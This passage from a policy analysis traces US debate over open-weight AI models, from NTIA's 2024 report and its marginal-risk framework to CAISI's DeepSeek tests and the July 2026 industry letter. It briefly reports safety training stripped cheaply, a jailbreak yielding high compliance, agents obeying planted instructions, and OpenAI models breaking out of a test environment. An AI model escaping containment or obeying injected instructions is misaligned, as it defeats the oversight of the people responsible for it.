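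The center's reasoning counts less strongly against a reporting rule like Biden's than that conclusion suggests. It considered a duty to inform a regulator more likely to survive in court than a duty to inform the public, and much more likely to survive than a licensing requirement. It was less sure about reports due before publication. A judge might see them as a chance for officials to pressure a developer not to publish, or might accept that the government needs to know about a serious danger in time to act.

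## What the NTIA report concluded, and what followed

In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It published the report on 30 July 2024, four days after the deadline for sending it to the President. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions were needed or to rule them out for future models. The agency had held two public events and counted 332 comments, 30 fewer than the Open Source Initiative's figure.

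### What NTIA made of the evidence

NTIA adopted the idea of marginal risk and set three conditions for restricting the publication of model weights. The danger had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It also had to be greater for dual-use foundation models than for smaller models or other technology, such as search engines. Finally, officials had to ask whether a future model would add to the danger from weights that people could already download, since no rule could recall those.

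Under the last condition, small increases in risk could still add up across releases. NTIA warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another, but offered no method for adding up the increases.

The NTIA contradicted itself slightly on weapons. It wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, but in a neighbouring passage it called the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines unclear. It thought the largest added hacking risk in the near term might come from phishing and other ways of tricking people, and cited a report that Llama 2 may have helped criminals steal employees' login details.

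The report's examples of what people can do with published weights are more worrying. One study that NTIA cited removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final" once the weights are public.

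NTIA read the order's "tens of billions" of parameters as 10 billion or more, half the minimum Zvi Mowshowitz had assumed. This still excluded from the consultation Evo, which has about 7 billion parameters, and many capable open models. NTIA listed the exclusion as a limitation of its report.

NTIA also conceded that waiting for evidence might mean acting too late, because researchers mostly study models that are already public and learn little from them about the next one. It proposed monitoring the best closed models, because open models were likely to match them within "months or years".

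### The options it weighed

NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them. Restrictions could range from a licence requirement to a staged release, in which a developer gives access to more people as it learns about the risks. NTIA thought restrictions might keep some models from terrorists and hostile governments. But they would also hamper safety research and could drive investment abroad, and the risks would remain if other countries kept publishing weights.

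NTIA chose monitoring over a hands-off policy, which it said would leave officials knowing less about how the risks were developing. A hands-off policy would have burdened developers least, and the government could have gone further by promoting openness through subsidies or its own purchases. NTIA admitted that monitoring would cost the government a lot and might be expensive for small companies too. Compulsory disclosures could also expose trade secrets.

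NTIA's decision to monitor open weights rather than restrict them was less favorable to the open-source movement than the headlines might suggest. Monitoring requires information, and NTIA was prepared to compel companies to provide it. An endnote cites the order's reporting rule as one of the steps the government had already taken to collect better evidence. NTIA therefore endorsed the purpose of the rule that open-source advocates had attacked.

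### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

One of the three steps in NTIA's plan was to collect evidence. The agency said the government should support research, standardise tests and, where it had the legal authority, require audits of certain closed models. The agency was most interested in closed models more capable than the best open ones, because similar capabilities might soon be available to everyone. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models needed testing before a developer published the weights.

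To evaluate the evidence, officials would choose indicators for each risk and decide in advance what level should make them consider intervening. NTIA gave an invented example about weapons in an appendix. The columns below show the least qualified person whom a model would enable to make a weapon, and the rows show how that person could get the materials:

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
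| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local shop or internet search | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models or materials | materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models or materials | no action |
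| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | models | models | no action | no action |

"Models" means restricting certain open weights and access to certain closed models. "Materials" means restricting weapon ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service. For example, if a model let someone with a master's degree make a weapon from ingredients that a specialist supplier could sell without restriction, officials would consider limiting either the models or the ingredients.

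NTIA meant the table to illustrate a method and left real thresholds to experts on each danger. But the table shows how far the agency had moved from the order's approach. The trigger for a response is what people can do with a model, and the response may not involve AI. The table does not include the number of operations used in training.

The third step was to act, but NTIA wanted restrictions only when the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits, and it said limits on access would need significant evidence. The government could then forbid all distribution of a model, or let the public use it only on the developer's servers. It could also order websites to remove restricted weights. The report mentions export law as one possible legal basis. Less than six months later, BIS published its export rule on model weights, which exempted open weights.

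NTIA acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. The recommendation therefore depended on hiring experts and developing tests that did not yet exist.

### What NTIA wrote about compute and parameters

NTIA's view of compute was close to Heim and Koessler's. It called the number of operations used in training a rough estimate of a model's ability, useful as a first step in finding models that deserve more scrutiny. It doubted that any such number would stay useful for long, because algorithms, chips and model designs keep changing. In the same passage, it referred to "floating point operations per second (FLOPS)", a measure of speed, when it meant the total number of operations, a mistake that critics of the order had also made in 2023.

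In the report's main example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on several tests, although only the older model had enough parameters to meet the order's definition. NTIA listed ten features that officials might consider, including training compute, the number of parameters, the quality and confidentiality of the data, results on particular tasks and how many people use the model. It did not weight them. A list this long is better than a single number for a careful review, but a developer could not use it to work out in advance whether a rule applied.

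An endnote discusses the dispute over whether a threshold should rise or fall, without supporting either side. It adds one argument for covering fewer models as training gets cheaper, that a rule could become impossible to enforce when very many people can train a model it covers.

The endnote cites a rule of thumb from the former chief executive of Mosaic, an AI company, that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls to a quarter each year. If that held for three years, an ability that cost $126 million in October 2023 would cost about $2 million in October 2026. This cost falls much faster than the price of computing alone because it also reflects better methods. A threshold that tracked ability would therefore have covered small developers years before the fixed one did.

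NTIA had asked the public whether a cutoff such as 10^26 operations was useful in the long term. In its report, the agency made no recommendation on whether to keep, raise or lower that number.

### How far the comments shaped the report

NTIA cites the comments in great detail. One endnote alone quotes 17 of them in support of considering marginal risk, among them those from Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, GitHub, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the US Chamber of Commerce. It also cites the joint letter of 25 March and Kapoor and colleagues' paper. The main requests fared as follows:

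| Request | Made by | NTIA's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare open models with closed ones and existing tools | the Stanford scholars, Meta and many others | adopted |
| Require evidence before restricting weights | the Stanford scholars, GitHub | adopted |
| Find better measures of risk than training compute | the joint letter | adopted in part; kept compute as a first step |
| Tie thresholds to the results of tests | The Future Society | adopted in part, alongside indicators unrelated to AI |
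| Try narrow remedies before broad limits | the joint letter | adopted in part; told officials to consider measures that leave weights alone |
| Allow open weights even for the most capable models | Databricks | accepted for the time being, rejected as a permanent rule |
| Treat open and closed models alike | Andreessen Horowitz | rejected; kept the option of restricting weights alone |
| Hold a public comment period before any export controls | the joint letter | not taken up |
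| Publish only with confidence that no harm will follow | MIRI | rejected |

The requests that NTIA adopted came mostly from supporters of openness, who also wrote most of the comments it quoted on marginal risk. But this is weak evidence that they influenced the report. In its request for comment, NTIA had already asked for a comparison with closed models and other technology, and its introduction had leaned towards openness. The comments may have confirmed what officials already thought.

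Some of the report's content cannot have come from comments sent by the deadline. Its best example against parameter counts was Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, about three weeks after the comment period closed. For the idea of compulsory audits, NTIA cited its own report on AI accountability, published in March.

Of the comments the NTIA report quotes, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's came closest to the agency's final position. The center did not want export controls on open models yet, but it thought models with biological abilities were dangerous enough that the government should prepare such controls. The NTIA took much the same view of restrictions in general. Neither MIRI nor Databricks, which were near opposite ends of the debate, got the rule it wanted.

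The administration also had its own reasons to favour open models. Some officials were worried about the power of the largest technology companies, and anti-monopoly groups had urged the administration to support open software. The report quotes a statement from 10 July 2024 in which Federal Trade Commission staff said open weights could bring more competition, more choice and lower costs, as open-source software had. NTIA's summary lists a less concentrated market among the main benefits.

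The report's fuller discussion is more cautious. NTIA expected open weights to help companies that build applications more than those trying to compete with OpenAI or Google, because training a leading model still takes vast resources. It also quoted Mozilla's warning that large companies might exploit openness. Concern about competition can explain the report's favourable tone, but it doesn't explain why NTIA kept the option of restricting weights.

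The evidence alone may explain the report's conclusion. Even MIRI doubted that the models of early 2024 could cause a catastrophe, so the NTIA could have reached the same conclusion without receiving any comments. The comments probably affected the report's vocabulary and legal caution more than its main recommendation, but people outside the agency cannot measure their effect without a draft from before the consultation.

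### The delay between closed and open models

NTIA wanted the government to measure how long open models take to match the best closed ones, a delay it called the "policymaking runway". Commenters had disagreed about its length. According to NTIA, the Center for AI Policy estimated about 18 months from test scores. Unlearn.AI, a health technology company, thought open models took six months to a year to match OpenAI's. Stability AI, which publishes open models, said the delay had been 28 months for GPT-2 but only about eight for GPT-3.5. Meta said no general estimate was possible, and EleutherAI said the answer depended mainly on whether someone kept paying for open models.

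More recent estimates of the delay are shorter. In May 2026, Epoch AI put it at about four months, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated four to seven months, but it considered only cyber tasks. The 2024 commenters used different methods, so the drop from 18 months to four does not measure the change exactly.

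Both newer figures are limited guides to danger. An average across many tests can hide a much longer or shorter delay for one ability, such as planning a biological attack. The institute's range avoids this problem for hacking, but it is not a guide to the delay in biology. Test scores can also overstate a model's ability if its developer has trained it to do well on popular tests.

A government with early access to a closed model gains some time, because the model exists inside the company before its release. Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on an existing model's answers to a very large number of questions, can reduce the time available. The developer of an open model can start distilling a closed model as soon as it goes on sale.

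The four-month lag between closed models and open ones is shorter than the time the Biden administration needed for either of its main steps on this subject. The NTIA report came nine months after the executive order, and BIS had still not finished its reporting rule when Trump revoked the order, more than four months after the rule was proposed. An administration that waited to see a dangerous ability in a closed model before drafting a rule would probably finish after an open model with the same ability was released. NTIA's advice to decide on thresholds and responses beforehand was therefore more important in 2026 than when NTIA gave it.

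### What monitoring the government built

The government lost one source of evidence in January 2025, when the revocation of Biden's order ended the reporting duty. NTIA had expected the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, to test leading models. The institute survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Companies gave it access to their unreleased models voluntarily.

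In September 2025, CAISI also published an evaluation of three open-weight models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, comparing them with American models on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on almost all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

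The second finding matters to a business that lets a model read its email, because a stranger could plant instructions in a message. The first is less informative about the risk from open weights, since fine-tuning can remove an open model's safeguards anyway.

The evaluation also compared Chinese models with American ones, whereas NTIA's question was about marginal risk, which depends on the difference between open and closed models. The results came too late to affect publication, since DeepSeek had posted the first of the three models eight months earlier. This kind of testing can help warn users about weights that are already public, but NTIA had wanted tests that would help officials anticipate developments.

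Trump's June 2026 order came closer to that, but it covers only cyber abilities and its threshold is classified. NTIA had wanted test results made public as far as possible, partly so that outside researchers could check them.

### Support for open models, and doubts about Chinese ones

The Trump administration supported open weights more explicitly than Biden's had. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading American open models because, it said, open models could become global standards in business and research. It also said that developers should decide whether to publish their weights. The plan asked NTIA to help small and medium-sized companies adopt open models, and CAISI to examine Chinese models for security flaws and political bias.

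Meanwhile, Chinese companies were publishing many of the most popular open models. In 2025, the Commerce Department considered blocking access to these companies' software, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). Reports of a renewed push for a ban appeared around 20 July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

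In the debate of 2023 and 2024, officials worried mostly about what foreigners might do with American weights. A ban on Chinese models would instead limit what Americans could download, and would affect startups that used those models because they were cheap and good. It would also do little to stop attackers in other countries, who could still get the files.

Fortune (2026) reports that the Chinese startup Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 the week before the industry letter and said it rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A White House official claimed that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied this, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026).

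Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the administration supported open-source AI but that "open source is not open season on American IP". He threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for Chinese firms that secretly distilled American models on a large scale. An Entity List designation restricts exports to a foreign company, but it would not by itself stop Americans from using weights that the company had already posted. Sanctions could go further by forbidding dealings with the company.

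The administration was undecided, and perhaps divided, about how to respond to Chinese models. During the debate, the White House adviser David Sacks publicly championed open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). On 22 July more than 200 startups wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to oppose an outright ban. They argued that a ban would weaken American startups and create a monopoly among the AI giants, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Critics of Biden's order had made the same argument about American open models in 2023.

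### The letter of 24 July 2026

Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories wanted policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and pay for shared datasets and tests. They also asked policymakers not to treat all distillation as theft, since developers commonly use it to improve their own models. They wanted specific laws and contracts to deal with unlawful copying. The letter does not mention China, Moonshot or compute thresholds.

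Nvidia and the other signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They cited no measurements for either claim. A company could also defend its network with a capable closed model, so the first argument is strongest for defenders who cannot get access to one or cannot send their data to an outside company.

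Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the opposite view. Axios reports that he argued open models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can withdraw or update published weights. NTIA had accepted this point about weights in 2024 but had not considered it sufficient reason for a restriction. By July 2026 open models were much more capable and trailed closed models by less, so NTIA's evidence was out of date. A new assessment might still oppose restrictions, but it could not rely on the 2024 tests.

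That same month, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, which showed that closed models can also fail dangerously, as the signatories said. But a developer can stop running a closed model after such an incident, which supports Amodei's argument.

The signatories had commercial interests in the outcome. Axios points out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips. Tom's Hardware noted that none of the original 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. According to another Fortune article (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which was an original signatory, had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models.

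Accounts differ on whether OpenAI signed because the list kept growing:

| Date | Signatories | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 July, first version | 25 | absent |
| 25 July, Chinese news agency report | 32 | included |
| 2 August | 235 | included |
| 3 August | more than 270 | included |

The 25 July figure comes from Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), so OpenAI must have joined within about a day. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives the 2 August count and calls OpenAI a later signer. The list of Nvidia's co-signers on Microsoft's website, as of 18 September 2026, also includes Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

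OpenAI and Google sell some of the most capable closed models, so their signatures weaken the simple claim that such companies want the government to ban open ones. But signing committed them to very little. The letter includes no call for any company to publish its best model, and signatories can still support restrictions they do not consider premature. OpenAI, for example, could sign it and still ask for action against a Chinese competitor.
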